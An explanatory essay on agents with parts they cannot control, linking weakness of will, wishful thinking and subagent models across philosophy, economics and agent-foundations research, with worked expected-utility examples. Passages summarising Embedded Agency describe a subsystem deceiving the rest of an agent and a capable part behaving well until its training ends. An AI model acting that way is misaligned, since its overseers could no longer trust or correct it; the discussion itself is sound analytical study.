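# Agents with a part they cannot control: wishful thinking, weakness of will and what to treat as fixed

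## What it means to have a part one cannot control

People often have beliefs, cravings or habits that they do not endorse and cannot remove by deciding to. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, mostly under the name of weakness of will. Economists model it as conflict between several selves in one person. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies reasoning and choice in idealised agents, face the same difficulty when they describe a decision-maker made of parts. The three fields differ on what an agent chooses and what it must take as given. This matters most when the uncontrolled part is biased towards what the agent wishes were true, because it then distorts the information the agent uses to decide.

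### The project

Suppose an agent has to accept or decline a project. If the project succeeds the agent gains 100, and if it fails the agent loses 60. Declining brings 0. The evidence gives success a probability of 0.3. Decision theorists compare such options by expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. Accepting is then worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−60) = 30 − 42 = −12,

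so the agent should decline. For any probability p of success the sum is 100p − 60(1 − p), or 160p − 60, which equals zero at p = 0.375. Accepting is the better option above this break-even probability and the worse one below it.

The same agent might also have a part that keeps convincing it that the project will succeed, even though it has read the evidence and can recite the figure of 0.3. If this conviction raises the probability the agent acts on to, say, 0.5, the same calculation gives +20, and the agent accepts a project that loses 12 on average. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but the probability it used is too high.

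Expected utility requires an agent's probabilities to be independent of its values, and in wishful thinking the values influence the probabilities. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021), which develops a logic of belief and desire, models ideal agents as ranking worlds by plausibility independently of how they rank them by desirability. It describes a wishful thinker as an agent who systematically believes what she strongly desires when she has no reason to believe the contrary. The agent with the project is in a worse state, because its conviction persists even though it has a reason to believe the contrary. In both cases, this report uses "wishful component" to mean a component that raises the believed probability of outcomes the agent likes, by an amount that a simple formula can describe.

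### Planner, component and two kinds of control

The textbook model of choice does not allow for a part the agent cannot control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the model with Alexei, a video-game player who acts on the game only through the controller and can think of himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom". The agent with the project is in the position of the paper's other character, Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is made of the same pieces as the rest of it, so she has to worry about threats from within as well as from outside, and her own choice is one more fact about the world she is reasoning about.

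The planner is the part of the agent that deliberates and whose choice is in question. The component is the part that the agent cannot change by deciding to. *The monkey and the machine* (Christiano, 2017) describes a similar two-part picture, a dual process theory in which two different kinds of process share one mind. Christiano presents it as his working model of his own brain and recommends it because he thinks a simple picture of one's own brain is useful.

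Defining the two parts by what deciding can and cannot change avoids having to locate them in the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reports researcher Steven Byrnes's view that the brain has a learning subsystem, chiefly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, which builds a model of the world and generates plans, and a separate steering subsystem. One might treat the learning subsystem as the planner and assign every unwelcome urge to the steering subsystem. A commenter on the forum essay *The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved* accepts a division between the neocortex and an older "monkey brain" but rejects that use of it, holding that all motivations come from the older part, including those that people credit to willpower. If so, the wish to decline a bad project and the wish to take it have the same source, and no anatomical boundary separates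 the planner from the part it cannot control.

An agent has direct control over something if deciding on it now is enough to bring it about, and indirect control if the agent can influence it through other acts. In an exchange about depression in the comments to his *Which Parts Are Me* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that wishing the brain would stop releasing certain neurotransmitters "doesn't command your brain", though the wish can keep a depressed person from being swept away by the feeling. The person has no direct control over the mood but can partly control it indirectly by taking an antidepressant, in which case one part of the brain acts against another.

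The same holds for the project. Suppose the planner concludes tonight that it should decline, but knows from past meetings that there is a 0.8 chance it will accept once the client is in the room. An agent's forecast of its own future choices is called a self-prediction. Going to the meeting then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so the planner should be willing to pay up to that amount to send a colleague with firm instructions to decline. It might also adopt a rule, such as declining whenever the probability of success, given the evidence, is below 0.375, however sure it feels. A policy is a rule that settles what to do in every situation that may arise. Policies matter here because the component will still be there for the next project.

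Components also differ in whether they adjust to how the planner treats them. A subprocess follows a rule and does not adjust. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on why people believe what suits them, gives the simple example of someone with an injured foot who begins to walk differently, perhaps without noticing, because pain has lowered the weight of the normal gait. A subagent has its own goals and beliefs and can adjust. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a subagent whose only aim is to make money. The subagent might then propose plans that look like mere money-making but would destroy the world. If the planner began to discount the conviction about the project by half, a subprocess would go on producing the same conviction, whereas a subagent could produce a stronger one or a better argument.

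Salamon's *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010) describes a component much like the one in the example. A mind that learns from internal signals of success, such as a sense of status, will strengthen whatever raises those signals, including trains of thought that raise them without achieving anything. Salamon concludes that the problem goes beyond conscious wishful thinking, and that people carry a "sphexish, half-alien mind" that distorts their beliefs through their motives, angles of analysis, and choice of reading and discussion partners. For example, someone who values effective methods may decide that their lifelong habit of typing with two fingers is effective, and someone who values treating friends well may decide that a quarrel was entirely the friend's fault.

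The description combines a subprocess with a subagent. "Sphexish" refers to the digger wasp *Sphex*, a stock example of an animal that repeats a fixed routine after it has lost its point. Such a routine is a subprocess, whereas an alien mind would be a subagent. Reinforcement, the mechanism Salamon proposes, needs only a subprocess. It also acts at an earlier stage than the project example considers. If the component influences which reports the agent reads, the figure of 0.3 may itself be too high, and correcting the final feeling will not fix it. The example excludes this problem by assuming that the evidence supports 0.3 and that the planner knows it.

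### A belief, a desire and the last step

An agent may lack direct control at different points between evidence and action. In Salamon's haunted house example, the agent lacks direct control over a belief. A visitor who understands that there are no ghosts still expects them in the dark corridor, because the abstract knowledge does not reach the part of the mind that produces the expectation. The conviction about the project is a belief of this kind.

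The part one cannot control can be a desire. An ex-smoker who commented on Yudkowsky's essay could not stop craving nicotine by choosing to, but gave the craving a name and thought "the beast is hungry" instead of "I want a smoke". That attempt to quit followed four or five failures and had lasted nearly ten years, though the commenter also credited having had plenty of practice at quitting.

An uncontrollable desire raises a difficulty that an uncontrollable belief does not. Suppose the agent longs for the triumph of pulling the project off, and this longing adds 40 to the value of success. Accepting is then worth 0.3 × 140 − 42 = 0, so the agent is indifferent. Evidence about the project cannot settle whether those 40 points should count, whereas the planner can see that the conviction of success is out of line with the evidence.

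The last step, from decision to action, can fail even when beliefs and desires look much as they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of someone who judges that it is time to start grading papers but stays on the couch in front of the television. Acting against one's own judgement of what is best is traditionally called akrasia, from the Greek for lack of self-control. Under Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, an agent acts akratically when it does b intentionally, believes that an alternative a is open, and judges that, all things considered, a would be better than b. An akratic agent offered the project concludes that it should decline and believes that it can, but signs anyway.

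Davidson's second condition makes it hard to say what a part one cannot control would be. If the agent could have declined, it is unclear what was out of its control, and if it could not, the case looks like compulsion. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare went further and held that nobody freely acts against a sincere judgement about what to do. In apparent cases, he thought, the person either is psychologically unable to do otherwise, like Medea, or only pays lip service to the judgement. J. L. Austin's counterexample is a diner at High Table who takes two segments of an ice-cream bombe cut into one segment per person. The diner may be going against his principles, but he does not snatch or lose control of himself. Austin remarked that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

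Austin's case is convincing, but the idea of an uncontrolled part is still coherent if we specify whose control is missing. The diner as a whole acts freely, but the verdict reached by the diner's planner was not enough to produce the action. *Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind* (2020) discusses a related objection by the philosopher R. Jay Wallace to models on which the strongest desire produces the act. Wallace argues that such models cannot account for how an agent that has reached a judgement determines what it does on the basis of that judgement. An agent may manage this last step on most days and reliably fail at it in one sort of situation, and for planning purposes a reliable failure is enough to count as a component.

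### Three ways of attending to a component

Once the planner knows about the component, advice to "pay attention to it" can mean noticing what the component does, using that as evidence, or letting the component influence the action.

Noticing is the least demanding. The essay *Tentatively considering emotional stories* says that people habitually either push an unpleasant emotion out of mind or accept its story and act on it. It also describes a third option, which is to stay aware of the emotion and curious about whether its story is true. In the project case, this means noticing "there is the feeling of certainty again" and leaving the probability at 0.3. The ex-smoker did much the same with a desire.

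Sometimes the planner should go further and use the component as evidence. Nomy Arpaly's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who has always judged it best to finish her degree. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. But her talents do not suit the field, and her feelings are good evidence of this. A comment on Salamon's post similarly advises keeping intuitions in view even when their source is unknown, and asking where they come from.

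A conviction is evidence of success only to the extent that it is more common before successes than before failures. If the agent feels certain before every project, the feeling is not evidence of success and the probability stays at 0.3. But if past records show the feeling before 90 per cent of the projects that succeeded and 50 per cent of those that failed, then by Bayes' rule the probability of success given the feeling is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or about 0.44, and accepting is worth roughly +10. The feeling has to be more than 1.4 times as common before successes as before failures to raise the probability above 0.375. A planner will therefore lose money if it always acts on the feeling in the first case or always ignores it in the second.

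Letting the component move the action means accepting because one feels sure, without any such check. This can happen without the agent noticing anything, as with the limp. From here on, "attending to the component" means noticing what it does and using that as information in the decision, but does not include giving way to it.

### What to treat as fixed, and what to do then

An agent can form a view of its own future by weighing evidence or by deciding what to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) disputes the idea, inherited from Kant, that prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints and that any attempt to combine them is illicit or a sign of bad faith. On the evening before the meeting, the planner has decided to decline but, on the evidence, assigns probability 0.8 to accepting. To treat something as fixed is to hold it constant while comparing options, as one does with the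 weather. The planner has to settle whether to treat tomorrow's acceptance as fixed or as one of its options.

The forum discussion under *On decision-prediction fixed points* contains very different views of what it means to have a part one cannot control. The post concerns agents that follow logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were selecting the output of its own decision procedure. It argues that if such an agent has a good enough model of itself, the model amounts to a decision, because it includes the thoughts that produce the choice. Conversely, someone who has made a decision and does not suffer from akrasia, or weakness of will, has correctly predicted their next action. The prediction and the decision match at what the post calls a fixed point, and some beliefs about oneself may make themselves true. The post concludes that akrasia should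 not exist in an agent that can predict itself well enough.

Commenters objected that a person can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. The author answered that perfect knowledge of one's own action rules out the thought of acting otherwise. One reply was that a person who knows precisely what a tic-tac-toe program will do can still ask what would happen if it made a different move. Another commenter modelled a human being as two agents in one skull. One writes blog posts and wants to get things done, while the other likes lying in bed and has at least partial control of the body. Predicting what the two will do does not stop it from happening. A further, more practical reply treated akrasia as "part of the world" and failing to navigate around it as a failure of knowledge.

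Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of akrasia. The post defines it as a mismatch between prediction and action, while Davidson defines it as a mismatch between judgement and action. An agent that judges it should decline, predicts that it will accept, and then accepts has predicted correctly but is still fully akratic in Davidson's sense. Self-prediction therefore eliminates akrasia in his sense only if the agent's decisions already suffice for its actions, with no other part able to override them at the last step. A commenter in the thread asks how a correct decision algorithm would turn two agents into one, and the post gives no mechanism. The practical formulation is more defensible because it tells the planner to send the colleague, without promising that the planner would decline in the room.

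Any agent of this kind faces two questions. The first is what the planner should treat as fixed: the conviction, the longing, tomorrow's signature, or perhaps its whole way of deciding. A planner that treats too little as fixed walks into the meeting trusting its resolve and loses 9.6 on average, but one that treats too much as fixed pays for a colleague it did not need, or accepts the project because it had predicted that it would. The second question is what to do about the component once its behaviour is taken as given. The planner might correct for the conviction, ignore it, or avoid the situations that trigger it. It might also try to bargain with the component, which makes sense only if the component can keep a bargain.

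## Is the uncontrolled part an agent or only a process?

Only something with goals and beliefs can keep a bargain, so a planner that wants to bargain with the part it cannot control has to know whether that part is a subagent or a subprocess. Philosophers have mostly started with the more basic question of whether the mind has parts at all. Their arguments support the existence of parts more strongly than the existence of inner agents.

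### Parts or aspects

The oldest of these arguments is in Book IV of Plato's *Republic*. Its first premise is that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. Its second is that striving for something and rejecting it are opposites. Plato also argues that thirst in itself is a desire only for drink. This answers the objection that everyone desires what is good, so thirst would be a desire for good drink and would already include a judgement about whether to drink. But some people are thirsty and refuse to drink, so whatever urges them to drink must differ from whatever forbids it. Plato calls the first the appetitive part of the soul and the second the rational part.

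Plato uses the story of Leontius to argue for a third part, anger. Walking up from the port of Athens, Leontius notices corpses at the place of execution. He wants to look but is also disgusted, and for a time he covers his head. Then he runs up to the bodies and angrily tells his eyes to take their fill. Plato infers that anger is distinct from desire, because the two can fight. He also takes it to be distinct from reason, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

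Plato defends the first premise with examples. A man who stands still and waves his hands is at rest in one part and moving in another. A spinning top is at rest with respect to its axis and moving with respect to its circumference. An archer pushes the bow away with one hand and draws it back with the other. These examples also limit what follows from the premise. The axis and the circumference are two aspects of one solid top, and the archer moves both hands with one intention. Thirst and refusal could be related in either way. If the argument is sound, it shows a difference somewhere in the soul, but the two sides could still be agents, mechanisms or aspects of a single system.

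Wanting a drink and refusing it are also probably not opposites in the required sense. Someone who sees a reason to drink and a reason not to is in an ordinary conflict, which a single mind can settle by weighing the two. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, goes further and argues that judging what is best, all things considered, presupposes that the competing reasons are together in one division of the mind. He still thinks the mind has divisions, but puts the boundary elsewhere.

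### Causes that are not reasons

Davidson's argument in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) begins with how we explain ordinary actions. A belief and a desire explain an action if they meet two conditions. Their contents must show something attractive about the action, and they must cause it. Someone who wants to be healthy and believes that exercise brings health has a reason to exercise, but that reason explains why they exercise only if it caused them to do so.

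In irrational cases the second condition holds without the first. Davidson imagines a young man whose wish for a well-shaped calf causes him to believe he has one. The belief is pleasant, so he has a motive for holding it, but the wish is no evidence about his leg. In the same way, the agent with the project longs for success, and the longing makes the agent believe that the project will succeed without being evidence that it will.

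Davidson illustrates akrasia with a case adapted from Freud. A man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so nobody else will fall. On the tram home he realises that it may still stick out. He judges that going back is not worth the time and trouble, but goes back anyway. His desire to move the branch plays two roles. It is first one of the considerations he weighs, and is outweighed. It then makes him ignore his own principle of doing what he judges best. In this second role it is not a relevant reason, because wanting to move a branch is no argument against the principle.

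The argument for dividing the mind then runs as follows.

1. In irrational belief and action, a mental state causes something for which it is not a reason.
2. If we describe the cause as a blind force, the effect is merely non-rational, and we have not explained what was irrational about it.
3. If we describe the cause as a belief or desire, the usual pattern of explanation requires it to be a reason, and then the effect is rational.
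4. There is no such puzzle when cause and effect are in different minds. I want you to enter my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there, and you come in to look at it. My wish caused your visit but was not your reason for coming.
5. A single mind that behaves irrationally must therefore have parts that are related somewhat as two minds are.

For Davidson, the boundary between two parts of a mind lies where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. He requires little else of the parts. Each has beliefs, desires and other attitudes that fit together better than those of the whole mind do. The parts can overlap, and none of them needs a little agent inside it. They also don't have to be hidden from the person, since the young man may know that he believes what he does only because he wants to.

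Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* (2004), argues that none of this requires parts. In the garden, the wish causes the visit indirectly, because the visitor notices the flower. An akratic desire can also cause an action indirectly, by first making the agent ignore a principle, and this can happen in one undivided mind. Henden also thinks the dilemma in steps 2 and 3 depends on an ambiguity in the word "reason", which can mean something that justifies an action or something that motivates it. The man's desire to move the branch doesn't justify his return, because he has better reasons not to go back, but it still motivates him. The philosopher John Heil, whom *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* quotes and disagrees with, similarly holds that a desire can motivate someone more strongly than its place in their own ranking would suggest.

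The point about ambiguity holds for akrasia, which is Henden's subject, but not for wishful thinking. An outweighed desire to accept the project is still a reason to accept it, whereas a desire for the project to succeed is not evidence that it will. The point about indirect causes holds for wishful thinking too. The longing might draw the agent's attention to the encouraging pages of a report, which then give the agent reasons, though poor ones, for the conviction, and none of this requires a second mind.

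Henden also doubts that parts explain anything. If a part is by definition whatever produces irrationality, then citing it only redescribes the irrationality. Sebastian Gardner avoids this problem by defining parts as lasting clusters of attitudes around a goal. At a party, the desire for another drink might join a pleasure-seeking cluster and gain strength from it. But on this view every desire belongs to some cluster, including the desire to follow one's own judgement, so membership cannot explain why someone acted on one desire rather than the other. Henden prefers familiar mechanisms. The calming effect of wine catches someone's attention, a nearby reward attracts more than a distant one, or a smoker takes a cigarette to end the tension of resisting it. Any of these mechanisms could be a component.

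### What an inner censor would have to know

Some philosophers treat the parts as agents. For David Pears, as Henden presents him, a part can be a rational centre of agency that plans. The agent's cautionary belief that a certain step would be irrational is normally enough to prevent that step. The irrational part keeps the belief from having this effect, for example by distracting the rest of the mind or making up reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* says only that Pears at times seems willing to credit a part with agency in some incipient form. If the wishful component were able to plan in this way, the planner should expect it to try to counter the planner's moves.

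Jean-Paul Sartre made the classic objection in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Freud had supposed that a censor keeps unwelcome drives out of consciousness. Sartre replied that to hold a drive back, the censor has to recognise it, and recognise it as something to be hidden. The censor therefore both knows the truth and conceals it, which is the condition it was meant to explain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a closely related difficulty, the dynamic paradox. To deceive myself on purpose, I must know my strategy, but the strategy works only if I don't know it. Splitting the person into a deceiver and a deceived part removes the paradox only if neither part has to be split again. According to Henden, Gardner objects that agent-like parts lead to further rational parts within the irrational ones, and Mark Johnston objects that they lead to irrational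 parts within the rational ones. Either way, the result is a regress of little people in the head. Henden also objects that Pears's account is circular. Pears identifies the irrational part by the failure of the cautionary belief, but the part is also supposed to cause that failure, so it would have to act before it existed.

These objections do not apply to every kind of inner filter. A spam filter blocks messages by their features without understanding them, and a process that weakened any thought accompanied by anxiety could keep unwelcome thoughts away without understanding them either. How much a censor must know depends on how flexible it has to be. It needs to know very little to turn attention away from a painful page, but it would need a model of the facts it is hiding to prepare an excuse for a document that the client will produce tomorrow. Some psychologists report evidence that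 people pursue goals flexibly without being conscious of it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this research as controversial.

*Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (Johnston 1988) explains wishful belief by a blind process alone, a mental tropism comparable to a plant's turning towards light. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allison believes against the evidence that her daughter has no learning difficulties. The belief relieves her anxiety, and on Johnston's account that effect explains the bias without anyone having intended it. Johnston accepts that self-deceivers also believe the unwelcome truth at some level, but his account avoids the dynamic paradox because they have no strategy to hide from themselves.

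José Luis Bermúdez objects that strong desires often fail to bias people, and that an intention to acquire one particular belief would explain this while a blind tendency does not. Philosophers who follow Alfred Mele answer that the bias depends on how bad it would be for the person to be wrong. Josh loves a certain chocolate, and would rather believe falsely that no exploited farmers produced it than believe falsely that they did. If a false reassurance were likely to harm him more, he would demand better evidence for it. A rule that takes the harm of errors into account can therefore bias some beliefs and not others without any agent to apply it.

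Johnston's account is the better default for a wishful component. It explains ordinary cases without an inner deceiver, and an observer who suspects that the component is more than a tendency can look for behaviour that a tendency would not produce.

### Taking turns and winning outright

So far the planner and the component have been active at the same time, but parts might also take turns. Sebo's *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* describes someone who values career slightly above family at work and family slightly above career at home. We can describe this person as having a work self and a family self, which must compromise because they live together. Suppose they settle on leaving for work at nine, and the person thinks of this as what "I" prefer. One morning the family self is in control and cares more about staying in bed than about the compromise. The person can then judge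 both that "I" have most reason to leave at nine and that the part currently in control has most reason to leave at ten.

Leaving at ten is akratic on Sebo's account, because the person does what is best for "part of me" against a more comprehensive judgement about what is best for "me". The person holds both judgements when acting, so this is not just a change of mind. Sebo does not think it has to be irrational, but it often will be, because the selves have many aims that they can achieve only by coordinating, and on most questions neither is better placed to know the facts.

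Selves that can compromise are closer to subagents than to subprocesses. But Sebo also reverses the usual picture by treating the current self as the whole agent at that moment, and "me as a person" as an average over many situations that is useful but partly fictional. On this view, the self that resolves tonight to decline the project is one situational self speaking for the average, and the self that signs tomorrow is another. This fits an agent whose outlook changes when the client walks in. It fits less well when the agent feels certain and recites the figure of 0.3 at the same moment, because two selves are not taking turns.

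In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, Haas asks whether one part of an agent can resist another at the moment of action. Haas argues that computational models of choice rule out synchronic self-control in the strong sense, in which a person intentionally does not do what they most strongly desire to do, while still desiring it most and being free to do it.

In these models the brain has at least three decision systems. A hardwired system automatically approaches rewards and withdraws from punishments. A deliberative system represents sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest total value, as a chess player does when looking several moves ahead. A habitual system stores how well actions have turned out before, so that a commuter can take the usual route home without comparing alternatives. For each choice, every system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate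 its evaluation will be. The system with the highest estimated accuracy completes its evaluation, and the others shut down.

Suppose the agent's deliberative system values declining the project more highly, while its habitual system values accepting more highly because past acceptances went well. If the situation is familiar enough, the habitual system is estimated to be more accurate and takes control. The deliberative system is then inactive and cannot override the decision. If the deliberative system takes control instead, declining is already the most highly valued option, so there is nothing to override. In both cases the agent takes the option valued most highly by the system in control, which rules out strong self-control.

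Haas makes this argument against Chandra Sripada, who holds that a deliberative system can start a process that blocks a craving even while the craving remains the strongest desire. Haas objects that without a rule for choosing between systems, a person could decide both to eat a piece of pie and not to eat it. The conclusion depends heavily on which rule is used, however. Haas cites behavioural and neural evidence for a rule that chooses between systems by their accuracy but also mentions alternative proposals, and if a losing system kept some influence, resistance would be possible again.

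A weaker form of self-control is possible in any case. People don't always act on even very strong desires, and Haas thinks they control them best when they understand how the arbitration works. The deliberative system tends to determine what people do in unfamiliar situations, so the agent might do better to answer the client on an unfamiliar form than to rely on resolve in the usual meeting room. In economists' planner-doer models, by contrast, the planner has some power over a short-sighted doer, but using it reduces utility.

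### Committees and competing subsystems

Researchers in agent foundations speak of subagents more freely, partly because their definition of an agent requires less. In Wentworth's *Why Subagents?*, an agent is a system that chooses actions to maximise a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Wentworth considers an eater who prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. The eater will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent eater would accept either trade if it were free. Because the eater neither ranks one topping above the other nor treats them as equal, the preferences are incomplete, and no ordinary utility function describes them. But they contain no cycles, so nobody can exploit the eater by charging for a series of trades that ends where it began.

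A committee of two, each with a veto, produces exactly this behaviour. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. If each counts a wanted topping as 1 and its absence as 0, the options have these values:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee makes a change only if it leaves no member worse off. Both members allow a move from pepperoni to both toppings, but the first vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, including those that depend on how the agent reached its present state. Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee in most situations.

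This result is about how the behaviour can be represented. A single mechanism that refuses certain trades would behave in the same way as the committee, so we cannot infer from the behaviour that the agent contains separate members. The committee's members also have goals but follow a fixed rule. None bluffs or changes its vote in response to the others, whereas a subagent in the sense used here might.

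Vetoes can explain why someone who thinks it is time to grade papers stays on the couch, because a member that likes comfort can block the move. But they don't explain why the agent signs. Signing is a change from the status quo, and the planner expects an average loss of 12 from it, so a planner with a veto would block it. In the comments on the post, one reader suggests that people with a lot of akrasia are more like groups of subagents in a tug-of-war. Another replies that only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision need to agree. That would allow for the signature, since the planner might be too weak to count in the client's presence, but the model would then have to specify what makes a member strong. Wentworth also leaves out uncertainty, so the committee does not yet model a wishful belief.

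*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a part of *Embedded Agency* published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks how to keep the parts of an agent from working against one another. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with an epistemic subsystem that wants accurate beliefs and an instrumental subsystem that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes too capable, it may try to fool the epistemic one, because better news is easier to produce than better results. This would be wishful thinking carried out by a subagent. Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design and think it unrealistic to treat the two subsystems as separate agents, but they think conflict between subsystems is hard to avoid and give three reasons.

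One reason is that a large task needs subgoals, and a part that builds stairs may neglect the rest of the house. Another is that it is hard to reward a part for doing a task without also rewarding it for convincing the rest of the system that the task is done. The third is that designers who cannot build a solution directly may search for one by trial and error, and what they find may itself pursue a goal that only happened to go along with success. The paper's example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced organisms that want many other things. The paper advises against relying on outsmarting an intelligent part.

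In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, objects that subagents seem to need long-term goals to come into conflict, and doubts that they have them. When writing a post, Shah aims to make it good and rarely thinks about overall goals, but does not recheck every word or try to make each sentence as informative as possible. A part can have a goal and still work within a limited time, use a restricted set of actions or stick to normal strategies.

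The planner can bargain with the uncontrolled part only if that part has more than a goal. It must also care about how it will be treated later and be able to change what it does now because of that. For example, a component might aim to get the present project accepted and have no stake in later ones. The planner could not get it to hold back today by promising to accept a better project next month.

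### How the part responds to treatment

Calling the component an agent can also affect the person who does it. One objection from forum discussions of akrasia is that someone who blames a separate inner agent for wanting to surf the internet gets to feel superior to it while continuing to surf. The goal is the person's own, and attributing it to an inner opponent makes that harder to admit. Sebo has a related worry that people blame a drive they could not overcome because they would rather not take responsibility. Someone in the forum discussions also warns that people can come to behave as their model of the mind predicts, so a person who expects an inner opponent may start to act as if they had one. But such language can help. The ex-smoker who called a craving "the beast" did quit, and Kaj Sotala's model of protective parts uses similar language as a step towards cooperation.

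Testing the component is therefore better than deciding in advance what to call it. Psychologists already use a similar test to distinguish deliberative from habitual choice, as Haas explains. They devalue a reward that an animal or person has learned to pursue, for instance by overfeeding. If the pursuit stops, they attribute it to the deliberative system, which takes the new value into account, and if it continues, to the habitual system, which still relies on the old value. A planner can likewise change how it treats the component, by discounting, rewarding or threatening it, and see whether the component's behaviour adapts.

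Suppose the agent's records show that its feeling of certainty usually runs 0.2 above the probability the evidence supports, so the planner decides to count only a quarter of the excess. If the evidence supports 0.3 and the feeling is 0.5, the planner acts on 0.35 and declines the project, because the break-even probability is 0.375. A subprocess will keep adding 0.2. A subagent that wants projects accepted would have to push the feeling above 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.375. It would gain nothing by doing so when the evidence supports 0.5, because the planner will accept anyway, or when the evidence supports 0.1, because even complete certainty would raise the figure only to 0.325. A bias that grows after the discount, and most where it can change the decision, is therefore the sign of a subagent. The records should also cover the arguments that come to mind and the reports the agent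 chooses to read, because a subagent could influence the decision through those instead.

Rewards are harder to interpret, because a simple learning process also responds to them. If the planner celebrates every accepted project, reinforcement may strengthen the conviction over the following months. That shows only that the component learns from experience. A component that changed as soon as the planner promised a reward, before receiving one, would be acting on an expectation. For a single decision, the planner can treat a component that learns only from experience as a subprocess, but over many decisions it should remember that its reactions are training the component.

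Threats can also mislead because, if Johnston is right that anxiety feeds wishful belief, threatening to give up all future projects might strengthen the conviction even when no subagent is defying the planner. The planner can compare the threat's effect with that of unrelated bad news. A blind tendency should respond to both in much the same way, whereas a subagent should respond mainly to threats that depend on what it does.

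The test is better at revealing a subagent than at ruling one out. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a capable part which knows about its training might behave well until the training ends. They illustrate this with programs that print 1 for a long time and may eventually print 0. An observer who sees only the output may have to watch for a time that grows faster than any computable function of the program's length to be certain that it will never print 0. A constant bias of 0.2 under every treatment is good evidence that a feeling about a project is a subprocess, since the feeling has shown no sign of planning. The same result would be weaker evidence about a part capable enough to recognise the test.

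## Wishful thinking as a process with a rule

If the component added 0.2 to every probability, the planner could correct for it by subtracting 0.2. A real bias is unlikely to be so regular. It can't add 0.2 to a probability of 0.95, and there is little reason to expect any bias when the agent doesn't care about the outcome. Economists have proposed rules for wishful belief in which the size of the bias depends on the evidence and on what the agent stands to gain or lose. None of these rules requires a part of the agent that sets out to deceive the rest, although one describes belief and action as the result of a game between two mental processes.

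### The price of a pleasant belief

In standard economic models, an agent has no reason to hold false beliefs, because utility comes only from outcomes and wrong probabilities lead to worse decisions. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, add a benefit to optimistic beliefs. People enjoy or dread the future in advance, so someone who expects good news feels better today. An agent free to believe anything would then choose the most pleasant belief, so they also add a penalty that grows as the belief moves away from the evidence. They reason that experience rarely settles a question, but a belief becomes harder to justify the more plainly experience contradicts it. They do not model the mental mechanism, which might be selective memory or selective attention.

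Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i on the evidence, qᵢ the probability the agent comes to believe, and uᵢ the utility of the outcome. (Caplin and Leahy write γ̄ for p and γ for q.) For a given action, the agent's belief is the q that maximises

Σ qᵢuᵢ − (1/θ) Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The first sum is expected utility as the agent sees it, which here represents the pleasure of anticipation. The second is the relative entropy of q with respect to p, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The parameter θ (theta) measures how easily the agent's beliefs can depart from the evidence. When θ is zero, any departure carries an infinite penalty, and when θ is infinite, the agent can believe anything.

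To find the best belief, consider moving a little probability from outcome j to outcome i. For each unit moved, anticipated utility rises by uᵢ − uⱼ and the cost rises by (1/θ)[ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − ln(qⱼ/pⱼ)]. At the maximum these two amounts are equal, because otherwise a further move in one direction would help. Rearranging gives

qᵢ/qⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ) × exp(θ(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

Since this holds for every pair of outcomes, qᵢ is proportional to pᵢ × exp(θuᵢ). The wish multiplies the odds of the better outcome by a factor that depends only on θ and on how much better that outcome is. We call this change in the odds the tilt.

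In the project example, success is worth 100 and failure −60, a difference of 160. If θ is 0.01, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by e^1.6, or about 4.95. Based on the evidence, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the agent believes they are 2.12, a probability of about 0.68. Accepting then looks worth 0.68 × 100 − 0.32 × 60, or about +49, when it is really worth −12. The penalty for distorting the belief is about 31, so by its own reckoning the agent is still about 18 better off than if it declined. The value 0.01 is only an illustration and would change with the units of utility.

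Relative entropy is also a convenient assumption rather than a finding about the mind. Several later models keep the trade-off between pleasure and cost. One of them, in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024), replaces relative entropy with a threshold cost.

An agent that declines gets 0 whether or not the project would have succeeded, so it has nothing to gain from a false belief and still puts the probability of success at 0.3. With the same evidence, it would have put that probability at 0.68 if it had accepted. Caplin and Leahy mostly study sophisticated agents, who foresee how their action will affect their belief and choose the two together. Such an agent accepts the project partly for the pleasure of looking forward to it.

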